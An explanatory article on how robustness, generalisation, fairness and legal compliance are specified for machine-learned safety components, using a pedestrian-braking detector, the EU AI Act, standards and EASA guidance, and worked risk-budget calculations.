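# Robustness, generalisation, fairness and legal compliance as requirements for machine-learned components in safety-critical systems

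## What is required of a learned component in a safety-critical system

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can injure or kill people, or damage property or the environment. Examples include cars, aircraft, trains, nuclear reactors and radiotherapy machines. Many of these systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Those who build, buy or approve such systems commonly demand robustness, generalisation, fairness and legal compliance from that component.

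The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on machine learning in physical systems, takes its definitions of risk and safety from an international standards guide. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below that level. The level can be very low. Commercial jets in 2022 had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, and at that rate a person flying every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Working backwards from such a figure, engineers list the hazards, decide how unlikely each must be, and give each component safety requirements, which are checkable statements of what it must do to keep a hazard acceptably unlikely.

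### A camera that can apply the brakes

One example is a car that brakes by itself when someone steps in front of it. A camera behind the windscreen delivers thirty images a second. A learned component, the pedestrian detector, returns a set of boxes for each image, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the box is to contain a pedestrian. Hand-written code estimates the distance and closing speed for every box that scores above a chosen threshold, and applies the emergency brake if a collision is near.

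Engineers build the detector by supervised learning. They collect many street images, and people draw a box around each pedestrian and label it. A training program runs the images through a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The program repeatedly measures how far the network's boxes differ from the human ones and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Afterwards the engineers measure performance on test data, which are labelled images kept out of training, because good performance on the training images is weak evidence of good performance on new ones.

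Two numbers matter most in that test, recall and the number of false alarms. Recall is the share of the pedestrians in the images that the detector finds. If the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians and it finds 970, recall is 97%. A false alarm is a box where no pedestrian stands. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car does not brake. A false alarm can also hurt people, because a car that brakes hard on a clear road may be hit from behind. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also causes more false alarms. A requirement that names only one of the two numbers is nearly worthless, since a detector that reported a pedestrian everywhere in every image would have perfect recall.

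Any such figure holds only under certain conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as weather, place and speed, under which the system is meant to work. For the braking system, it might be paved city streets, speeds up to 60 km/h, daylight or street lighting, and no snow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* distinguishes an operational domain for the whole system from a more detailed ODD for the learned part. Conditions written for a whole aircraft are too coarse for engineers to know which data to collect. In the car, engineers would likewise have to replace "night" with ranges of brightness, glare and headlight reach.

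A car can leave the ODD its engineers specified, and the National Academies point out that detecting this often requires error-prone sensing. For example, a learned component that checks for fog will sometimes be wrong. Streets are also what the committee calls an open world, where new things appear even inside the ODD, such as a kind of vehicle that did not exist when the engineers collected their images.

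### Written and learned specifications

The hand-written part of the braking system is easy to check, at least in principle. Suppose the specification requires full braking when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. The code divides distance by closing speed and compares the result with 1.5. A reviewer can match this code to the sentence in the specification. A tester can enter 18 metres and 15 metres per second, which gives 1.2 seconds, and check whether the system commands full braking.

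The requirement "detect pedestrians" is hard to specify because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A survey of the research, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), calls "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. It has to include a wheelchair user, a child in a carnival costume and someone half hidden behind a mattress they are carrying, but exclude a life-size figure on a poster. Engineers can specify only parts of the concept.

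Training examples take the place of the missing definition. The National Academies regard them as the learned component's specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an image between known images should get an answer between theirs. Some learning algorithms have trouble meeting this assumption. An inspector cannot find the gaps by reading the network either, because its individual parameters mean nothing to a human reader.

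The examples also reflect the inconsistency of the people who labelled them. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Web pages are probably harder to classify than people in a street, so the figure does not apply directly to pedestrian detection, but the same problem occurs there. If a labeller draws a box around a man pushing a bicycle one month and leaves him out the next, the labels give the component a contradictory specification.

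Verification checks that engineers built a component to its specification, and validation checks that the specification was right for the purpose. In the hand-written code, verification shows that the car brakes at 1.5 seconds, and validation might show that 1.5 seconds is too late on a wet road. If the detector is required to achieve 99% recall on pedestrians at least 1.2 metres tall, it could pass verification and still miss a four-year-old who runs into the road, because the requirement doesn't cover children that short. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite a notable example of failure through poor requirements, the death of a pedestrian struck by an automated Uber vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

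Verification and validation are hard to separate for learned components. If the labellers never drew boxes around wheelchair users, the training and test data share the fault, and the detector scores better if it ignores them. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set, but validation is still needed to check that the property is the right one.

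### The four requirements

Robustness means that the detector keeps giving the right output when something disturbs its input. The disturbance may be accidental, such as a raindrop on the lens. Adversarial robustness means that the output stays right when someone alters the input on purpose, within stated limits, to cause an error. In the car, the detector would fail if a pedestrian's patterned jacket stopped it from drawing a box around them. Even changes invisible to the human eye can cause errors. The National Academies reproduce a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, classified as an ostrich after such a change.

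Generalisation means that the detector also works on inputs that were not in its training data, throughout its ODD. If the engineers collected their images in a dry summer, the detector may start to miss people under umbrellas in November. A difference between the data used in development and the data met in use is called a distribution shift, and a single input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD). A test may not reveal the weakness. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Test photographs gathered in the same way would have shown the same snow.

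Fairness means that the detector protects all groups of people equally well. The 97% recall in the test above could come from 900 adults, of whom the detector found 891, and 100 children, of whom it found 79. Recall would then be 99% for adults and 79% for children, but the difference would not be visible in the overall figure. Group fairness requires a chosen rate, here recall, to be equal or nearly equal across groups.

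Legal compliance means that the detector and the car around it satisfy the law wherever the manufacturer sells the car. Even if the detector works well, the car may be kept off the market because the manufacturer cannot produce the records that an authority demands. A detector may also miss children even when every document is in order.

One defect can breach several of these requirements at once. The low recall for children is both a hazard and a fairness failure, and it may also be a generalisation failure if few children appeared in the training images. The National Academies nevertheless leave fairness out of their study. They limit "safety" to physical harm to people, property and the environment, and place fairness in decision-making among the broader concerns of AI safety. That line is easy to draw for software that grants loans but not for an emergency brake, because the car is more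 likely to hit people from a group with lower recall.

### Where the four requirements came from

The four have no single founding document. Their main ancestor is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which a group of experts appointed by the Commission presented in April 2019, after a draft had drawn more than 500 public comments. Trustworthy AI, in their account, is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines then set out seven requirements:

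- people can oversee the system and make their own informed decisions
- the system is technically robust and safe
- it respects privacy, and its developers manage their data properly
- its users know that they are dealing with an AI system and can get an explanation of its decisions
- it is fair, avoids discrimination and is accessible to everyone
- it benefits society and spares the environment
- someone answers for its results, and those it harms can seek redress

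Fairness appears on this list by name, and legal compliance is covered by the word "lawful" in the opening definition. "Technical robustness and safety" is a broad entry that includes resilience, security, accuracy, reliability and a fallback plan. In July 2020 the same experts turned the guidelines into a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which developers can use to assess themselves.

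Generalisation became a separate requirement when aviation engineers took up the guidelines. EASA expects an applicant to begin with a "trustworthiness analysis" consisting of a safety assessment, a security assessment and an ethics-based assessment. The first two were already mandatory in aviation. For the third, EASA adapted the questions of the 2020 checklist to aircraft and air traffic control, under seven headings that it calls gears. It coined the term "learning assurance" for the technical work, which consists of planned and systematic actions to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and "provides sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

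Robustness and generalisation should be named separately because a component can have one without the other. The detector might tolerate any small change to a summer image and still fail in November. EASA will at first accept components built by supervised learning only below the two highest levels of design assurance, because nobody has yet settled how an applicant could show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at those levels.

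Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, the general European law on AI adopted in 2024, describes the guidelines' seven principles as non-binding. Recital 7 adds that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account, but recitals explain a law, and the duties themselves are in its articles. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis on safe and fair autonomous systems, counts the guidelines among the most influential attempts to define trustworthy AI, but finds no consensus on what makes a system trustworthy or who has the authority to decide. The four requirements are therefore a working selection, and another author could defend a different one.

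### Why learning theory and safety practice do not fit together

The National Academies report explains why an engineer cannot simply combine machine learning theory with safety engineering practice. The theory addresses when a trained model will perform well on new data, and safety engineers have decades of practice in making failures rare. The report was released in October 2025 and is based on knowledge up to the end of 2024.

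Machine learning theory usually assumes that the training data and all future data come from one unchanging probability distribution. If so, a low error on test data predicts a low error in use. The National Academies write that the distribution inevitably changes in real applications, and that the algorithms and the theory then fail. For example, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may be used on a very different mix of patients at a hospital for veterans.

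Even if nothing changed, the guarantee would be a problem because it concerns an average. Training lowers the average error, and the easiest way to do that is to perform well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is lying on the road after a fall. A detector that misses every one of them loses a hundredth of a percentage point of recall, which no developer would notice. A safety engineer, who weighs severity as well as frequency, might make these cases a high priority. The committee therefore found that learned components must keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions, including rare ones.

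Safety practice calls for written specifications, parts whose workings an inspector can follow, and extremely low failure rates. The National Academies compared an accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a common baseline error rate of 10⁻⁹ for safety-critical systems. Taken literally, this comparison makes the 3% error rate thirty million times too high.

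The comparison is rough because the detector's error rate is a share of photographs, while safety standards often state failure rates per hour of operation, and an error on one image does not necessarily make the brake fail. At thirty images a second, the detector processes 108,000 images an hour, and a 3% error rate would make 3,240 of them wrong. Most of those errors would do no harm, because the next image corrects them. But low sun that hides a pedestrian in one image is likely to hide the same pedestrian in the next thirty. The real gap therefore depends on how errors cluster, which a test on separate photographs cannot measure. Clustering alone is still unlikely to account for seven orders of magnitude.

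The National Academies warn that trying to close the gap by training for the worst case instead of the average can make a model perform poorly. A single model fitted to withstand every change of distribution can become extremely conservative; in the car, it might brake for shadows. The committee looks instead to the design of the whole system, for example to a radar that still works when the camera fails, or to a component that reports its own uncertainty. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, says that engineers should treat learned models as unreliable components and build a safe system around them.

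Existing standards give limited help. The National Academies note that many standards for safety-related systems do not directly consider machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it. The maker of the braking system therefore has to find out which rules apply before writing any requirements.

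## Finding out which laws and standards apply

Most safety law regulates whole products, so a manufacturer will not find its duties listed in a statute under "pedestrian detector". In the European Union, the manufacturer would naturally start with the AI Act, but for a car it soon has to turn to vehicle law. It has to establish whether the learned component is a safety component, which product law governs the product containing it, whether the AI Act applies directly or only through that law, and who will assess the result.

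### From the component to the law

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. An AI system built into a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component, the product falls under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The pedestrian detector meets both tests. The new definition excludes systems that serve only convenience, performance or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.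 An automatic parking system sold purely as a convenience is therefore still a safety component, because a malfunction could cause the car to run someone over.

A product also falls outside the high-risk class if the product law requires third-party assessment only because it might interfere with radio signals.

Annex I of the EU AI Act lists product laws in two sections, and the section a law is in largely determines how the Act affects the products it covers. For products in Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains, marine equipment and, since July 2026, machinery. Article 2(2) exempts these from nearly all of the Act. Only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112 still apply.

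Most of those last articles amend other laws. *Chapter 13 Final Provisions*, an index by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists Articles 107 and 109 as amending vehicle law and Article 108 as amending aviation law. *Article 108*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. This duty falls on the Commission, not the aircraft maker, and it is weak because the Commission could consider a requirement and conclude that an existing aviation rule already covers it. According to a recital to the 2026 amendment, however, the sector laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Until they do, the braking system maker's duties come from vehicle approval law, and the AI Act itself does not require it to make the detector accurate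 or robust.

A system can also be high-risk, independently of any product law, if its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives safety components in critical infrastructure, such as transport, as an example. A learned component that controls traffic signals could fall under this list even though the one in the car does not.

| Product with a learned safety component | Main EU product law | How the AI Act's requirements reach it | Who assesses it |
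|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144 | Through later vehicle rules | National type-approval authority |
| Aircraft | Regulation 2018/1139 | Through later aviation rules | EASA or a national aviation authority |
| Industrial machine | Regulation 2023/1230 | Through additions to machinery law, due by 2 August 2028 | Manufacturer or notified body, depending on the machine |
| Radiotherapy machine | Regulation 2017/745 | Directly, from 2 August 2028 | Notified body |

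Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets the law before sale. For Section A products, it follows the product law and also covers the AI requirements, so the maker of the radiotherapy machine goes through only one assessment. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Notified bodies that already work under a product law may also check the AI requirements if their competence to do so has been verified, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

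Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards, the European standards that give a presumption of legal compliance. A manufacturer whose product includes a high-risk AI system can still do this, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

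### The 2026 changes to dates and machinery

Accounts of the Digital Omnibus give different adoption dates because they refer to different steps. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, approved the text on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, the date in its official title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

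The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The legislators gave delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reasons. A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply to its category is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a manufacturer who lawfully sells one unit of an Annex I product in July 2028 may go on selling identical units for years without meeting the requirements.

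Machinery changed more than any other sector. It had been in Section A, where a robot maker would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union moved it to Section B, but on stricter terms than cars or aircraft. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and its rules on quality management, record keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. In the meantime, machine makers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Robot makers will probably have to meet much the same requirements as they would have under Section A, but in one law instead of two.

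Products that remain in Section A may also get some relief. The Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the matching AI Act duty can be reduced. The deadline for this in the published regulation is 2 August 2027, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives it as 2 August 2028. The Official Journal is the authoritative source for these dates.

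### What Articles 9, 10 and 15 require

Vehicle rules may one day reproduce these three articles, so the pedestrian detector can still serve as the example. The Act places the duties on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

The European Commission's official online text of *Article 9*, on risk management, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and revise the analysis as field data come in. The provider must design risks out as far as is technically feasible, control those that remain, and inform or train users. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable. The article does not specify who decides what is acceptable or by what measure.

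The article is more exact about testing. The provider must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. If the engineers set a threshold of 99% recall before the final test, they can't lower it to 97% after seeing the result. The article would have allowed them to set 95% at the start, as long as they could defend it. They would also have to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, which makes a recall of 79% for children very hard to ignore.

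Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the purpose. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting in which people will use the system. Of the requirements in the three articles, these are the closest to generalisation, a word that does not appear in Article 15. A provider whose street images were all taken in a dry summer would struggle to show that they represent the conditions in which a car is driven in November. Article 10 also sets duties on bias, which belong under fairness.

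The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the provider to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and keep it consistent throughout the system's lifecycle. In the instructions for use, the provider must also declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, for example through backup systems. It must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists several such attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake.

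### Two meanings of "robustness"

The EU AI Act treats a detector's resistance to adversarial examples as cybersecurity, whereas machine learning researchers would call it a form of robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), a legal analysis for machine learning researchers, explains that the Act distinguishes the two by the cause of the disturbance. Article 15(4), on robustness, covers unintentional causes such as noise or a distribution shift, while Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, covers deliberate ones.

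A patterned jacket can hide its wearer from a pedestrian detector. This is a robustness failure if a fashion house chose the pattern because it looked good, and a cybersecurity failure if someone computed the pattern to defeat such detectors. The evidence for the two belongs under different paragraphs, even though the camera receives the same image and the same retraining might fix both.

This division dates from the Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, which moved resilience to attack to cybersecurity. The 2019 ethics guidelines and a 2020 Commission white paper had both placed it under technical robustness. Recital 27 still has the old meaning of technical robustness, which Nolte and colleagues regard as a leftover from the drafting. An engineer who reads the recitals first will therefore misunderstand the articles.

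The wording also requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks, so Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness duty is somewhat stricter. They suggest the reason is that providers mostly control the causes of accidents but do not control attackers. That explanation is not very persuasive for cars, because manufacturers do not control the weather or what pedestrians wear. "As resilient as possible" also cannot be meant literally, since a manufacturer could always test for another year. Nolte and colleagues read the phrase together with the Act's references to the state of the art and to acceptable remaining risk, which brings its meaning closer to "appropriate". A court is unlikely to settle the point before the duties begin to apply.

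The split also causes trouble with other laws. A certificate under the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but that act defines cyber threats to include accidental events. The 2026 amendment confirmed another way to show compliance, through the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products. This will not help much with safety-critical systems, because that law excludes medical devices, cars and certified aircraft.

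Research on robustness usually concerns a model, whereas Article 15 of the Act applies to a whole system, including its sensors, backup functions and surrounding code. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider must assess each component and then combine the results, but the Act contains no method for combining them. The Act also does not define accuracy, although researchers commonly measure robustness as the loss of accuracy under disturbance. If rain lowers the detector's recall from 97% to 90% and leaves its false alarms unchanged, the robustness problem is visible when the provider reports recall but not when it reports only false alarms.

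### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Technical standards are supposed to fill these gaps. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the provider meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may prove compliance in another way, but it then has to persuade the authorities itself.

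The original deadline was 30 April 2025. Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists EN 18286:2026, on quality management, as published. It is one of the Act's main supporting standards, but the presumption begins only when the standard is cited. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a provider could follow it fully and still not know how to measure a detector's robustness.

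Accuracy and robustness used to share Part 2 of prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a European standard still in preparation). The German standards institute DIN now lists accuracy as Part 4, in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, and robustness as Part 5. Its project page for Part 2 still has the old title, above an abstract about transparency. DIN opened the projects for Parts 4 and 5 on 4 August 2026. By then, CEN's May 2026 drafts on risk management (*AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) had already gone out for comment.

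The standards therefore repeat the division in Article 15. A team that tests its detector against both raindrops and hostile patterns will probably need two documents, prEN 18229-5 and the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282. Parts 4 and 5 started late, which leaves little spare time before August 2028, since each must still pass public comment, a vote and the Commission's check. Manufacturers cannot use the self-assessment option without these parts or substitute specifications from the Commission, because that option depends on standards for every requirement.

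Even the finished texts may not contain the figure an engineer needs. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary of the accuracy draft, describes terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". A document that covers both lifts and tumour detection can explain how to choose and report a metric, but it is unlikely to set the recall required for pedestrian detection.

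### Aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices

Aviation has gone furthest towards rules written for learned components. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI and accompanying "acceptable means of compliance". As with harmonised standards, an applicant who follows these does not have to argue compliance from scratch. EASA planned a second proposal to connect the general specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's 2024 guidance does not cover the two highest levels of design assurance, so it offers no accepted route to approval for a function whose failure could bring down an airliner. Two industry standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, have worked on a joint process standard for learned components, ED-324/ARP6983.

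The car industry relies more on voluntary standards. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken chip in the camera. A detector that works as trained but misses a man behind a mattress has not malfunctioned in that sense. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards like this one, which come from the limits of a function rather than from a fault. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies both standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO uses to release material before a full standard is ready. None of the three is law, but a manufacturer that ignored them would struggle to convince an approval authority or a court that it had followed the state of the art.

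Binding vehicle rules come largely from the United Nations, whose vehicle regulations the EU and many other countries apply. The UN regulation on automated driving systems, which a working party approved in draft in January 2026, covers cars that drive themselves and requires the manufacturer to have an audited safety management system and a safety case. The braking system in this example only assists a human driver, so it falls under an older rule, UN Regulation No. 152, which sets numerical requirements. Pedestrian braking must work at least between 20 and 60 km/h, and in track tests with a dummy crossing at 5 km/h, the car must not exceed set impact speeds.

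Medical devices are the clearest case of direct application in the EU, since they stayed in Section A. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices under general medical device law and explains its expectations in guidance. In its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, report performance for relevant patient groups and plan how to monitor the device in use. FDA guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from it should expect questions, and the reviewer can withhold clearance until the answers are satisfactory.

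### Why the law rarely states a number

Robustness, generalisation and fairness are properties of the detector that engineers can try to measure, whereas legal compliance depends on the product, its paperwork and an authority. Manufacturers meet most of the duties described above by carrying out and recording tasks such as analysing risks, fixing thresholds in advance, documenting data and submitting to assessment. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply even if their detectors were of quite different quality.

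There are good reasons for writing the law this way. Article 15 applies to very different products, and no single error rate would suit them all. The right rate also depends on the rest of the system. A detector backed up by an independent radar can be allowed to miss more pedestrians than one that works alone. A rate that was ambitious in 2024 might also be far too lenient by 2028, and Parliament and Council would have to amend the law to change it. Nolte and colleagues add that complete protection against attacks is impossible because adversaries adapt to each defence, so requiring it would amount to a ban.

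However, the provider chooses the metric, sets the threshold and makes the first judgement of what risk is acceptable, so it has an obvious interest in choosing figures it can reach. The vagueness also harms honest companies, because they cannot know whether an authority will later find their 97% inappropriate. It has also delayed the law. The legislators left the details to standards written by a committee, and when the standards were late, they postponed the duties themselves. People who cross the street in front of the car have no say in the committee's work in practice, and they have no guaranteed minimum level of protection in the meantime.

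UN Regulation No. 152 shows that legislators can set numerical requirements when they regulate one function and describe the test exactly. Such a test covers only narrow conditions, so a car that stops for a dummy on a dry track in daylight may still fail to stop for a child in a carnival costume at dusk. A general law with no figures is defensible if more specific rules supply them, but for learned components those rules are mostly unfinished. For now, the manufacturer has to derive its own threshold from the hazards of its product and be ready to defend it to an assessor who has no official figure to compare it with.

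## Turning hazards into measurable requirements

To defend its own threshold, a manufacturer needs to show how it got from an injury it wants to prevent to a figure its engineers can test. The first step is hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the car could behave dangerously (such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, or braking hard on a clear road), the situations in which each would do harm, and how bad the harm would be.

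Engineers then grade each hazard. Under ISO 26262, they consider its severity, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved can still control it, then assign an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Aviation has similar grades, called development assurance levels, and also sets a numerical limit on how often each hazard may occur. For example, a failure that only slightly reduces safety margins or adds a little to the crew's workload counts as minor and may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours.

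Engineers have traditionally estimated a failure rate for hardware, because it fails at random. They assign software a level that determines how rigorously they must develop and check it, but they do not give it a probability of failure. A learned component is software, but its developers expect it to be wrong on some share of its inputs, and they can estimate that share. EASA therefore wants applicants to assign it a level and, where the safety assessment is quantitative, to estimate a probability for each way it can fail. The agency admits that linking probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research.

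### An invented budget for the braking system

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the hazard analysis concludes that the car can be allowed to fail to brake because of a missed pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours of driving, and that it needs to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours. There are then 10,000 such encounters in 10 million hours, so the detector can be allowed at most one failure in 10,000 encounters.

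An encounter lasts for many camera frames, or single images. Suppose that ten frames arrive while the car still has time to stop, that one detection is enough to apply the brake, and that errors are independent, so a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. The system then fails only if the detector misses the pedestrian in all ten frames. If it misses the pedestrian in 40% of frames, the probability of this is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, so a recall of 60% would be good enough.

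Now suppose a second detector misses only 0.1% of frames, but always with the same people. It fails to detect one pedestrian in 1,000, perhaps someone half hidden behind a mattress, in every frame, so more frames would not help. Its recall is 99.9%, but it fails in one encounter in 1,000, which is ten times the budget.

Real detectors are probably closer to the second case. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input. The requirement therefore has to limit failures per encounter as well as misses per frame, although confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters takes a very large test.

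The example overstates the acceptable miss rate in two other ways. First, it lets a single detection trigger the brake, which means a single false alarm can too. Engineers would probably require several detections, which lowers the miss rate they can accept. Second, it gives the detector the whole budget, when the brakes, the radar and the hand-written code need shares of it. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a probabilistic model of autonomous cars at junctions, shows how much the other parts can matter. The driving policy, which decides how the car acts on what its sensors detect, affected accident risk most. In some runs it failed 100 to 1,000 times more often after a perception error, but this made little difference because the model assumed that such errors were rare. A maker whose detector often fails could not rely on that result.

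### EASA's nine steps

Objective SA-01 in EASA's guidance requires applicants to carry out a safety assessment that covers whatever is specific to machine learning. EASA suggests nine steps for getting from the component's failures to its requirements. For the pedestrian detector, engineers would:

1. Describe the inputs and outputs of the learned part exactly, along with the ordinary code before and after it.
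2. List the ways it can fail, such as a missed pedestrian, a false alarm or a box in the wrong place.
3. Choose metrics and set provisional thresholds.
4. Work out how each metric translates into the probability of a failure.
5. Estimate the generalisation gap, the difference between the error measured during development and the error to be expected in operation, and add a margin to the metrics to cover it.
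6. Recalculate the probabilities with the margin included.
7. Work out how the later code changes them, for example by combining several frames.
8. Find the parts of the ODD where errors are unusually high, and reduce the risk there by changing the design or restricting use.
9. Write the safety requirements.

If the margin in step 5 is too large to be practical, the applicant can go back and constrain the training further or change the system around the component. EASA also warns that the errors in step 5 are averages. An average can hide a failure in an individual case, such as the person behind the mattress, so step 8 matters more than its late place in the list suggests.

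Duplicating a part for safety helps less when the copies' errors are correlated. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in 10,000 cases. But detectors trained on the same images may well miss the same people. EASA expects applicants to check that the errors of supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated.

### A worked example from aviation

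Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives such a requirement for an aircraft on the ground. A camera and a neural network look for "No Entry" signs and alert the crew when the aircraft approaches one. The pilots remain the main protection, so a missing alert counts as a minor hazard, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. Using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it, Pai allows the learned component 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. Pai then halves this limit because an average flight passes two signs, so the component may fail to confirm a sign at most twice in 10,000 taxi operations.

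The system has twelve images in which to find the sign and confirms a detection if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If errors are independent and the network misses the sign in 12.4% of images, the probability of failure is 2 in 10,000, the most the objective allows. Pai therefore sets 12.4% as the limit for the true miss rate and 10% as the limit in testing, which leaves a margin for the generalisation gap. At 10%, the calculated probability of failure is about a quarter of what the objective allows.

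Pai concedes that the errors are not independent, since the images are a continuous series from one moving camera. Pai argues, however, that the calculation only sets the requirements, which engineers must verify on real, correlated data. This is only partly convincing. If the network either found a sign in all twelve images or missed it in all twelve, a 10% miss rate per image would mean missing one sign in ten, 500 times the objective. Pai keeps a requirement on whole taxi operations alongside the per-image one, and only the whole-operation requirement would expose this fault. The per-image figure is a useful target for developers but weak evidence of safety. The derivation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

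### Why recall alone does not measure safety

Recall counts every missed pedestrian equally, even though missing someone ten metres ahead for half a second may be fatal and missing someone on a distant pavement for one frame is harmless. A detector can therefore raise its recall by finding more people in the distance without becoming any safer. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite research showing that neither high nor low recall translates directly into safe or unsafe operation.

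*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes working out which sequences of missed detections would lead to a crash and counting only the misses that contribute to them. In the case study, an automated car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. Its detector uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and processes ten frames a second. A tracker, which remembers objects from frame to frame, loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, the automated car will crash if it then stops braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five frames. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses. The metric is the share of frames in which the detector misses the car directly ahead.

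In test data from summer daytime driving in a small city, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used 6.7% and 11.0% instead. Assuming independent errors, they calculated that at most about one approach in 10,000 would contain enough misses for a crash. Crowded scenes accounted for almost nine-tenths of that figure, even though the detector had done slightly better in them, because 67 frames were too few to rule out a high miss rate. The easiest way to improve the result would therefore be to collect more crowded test frames rather than change the detector.

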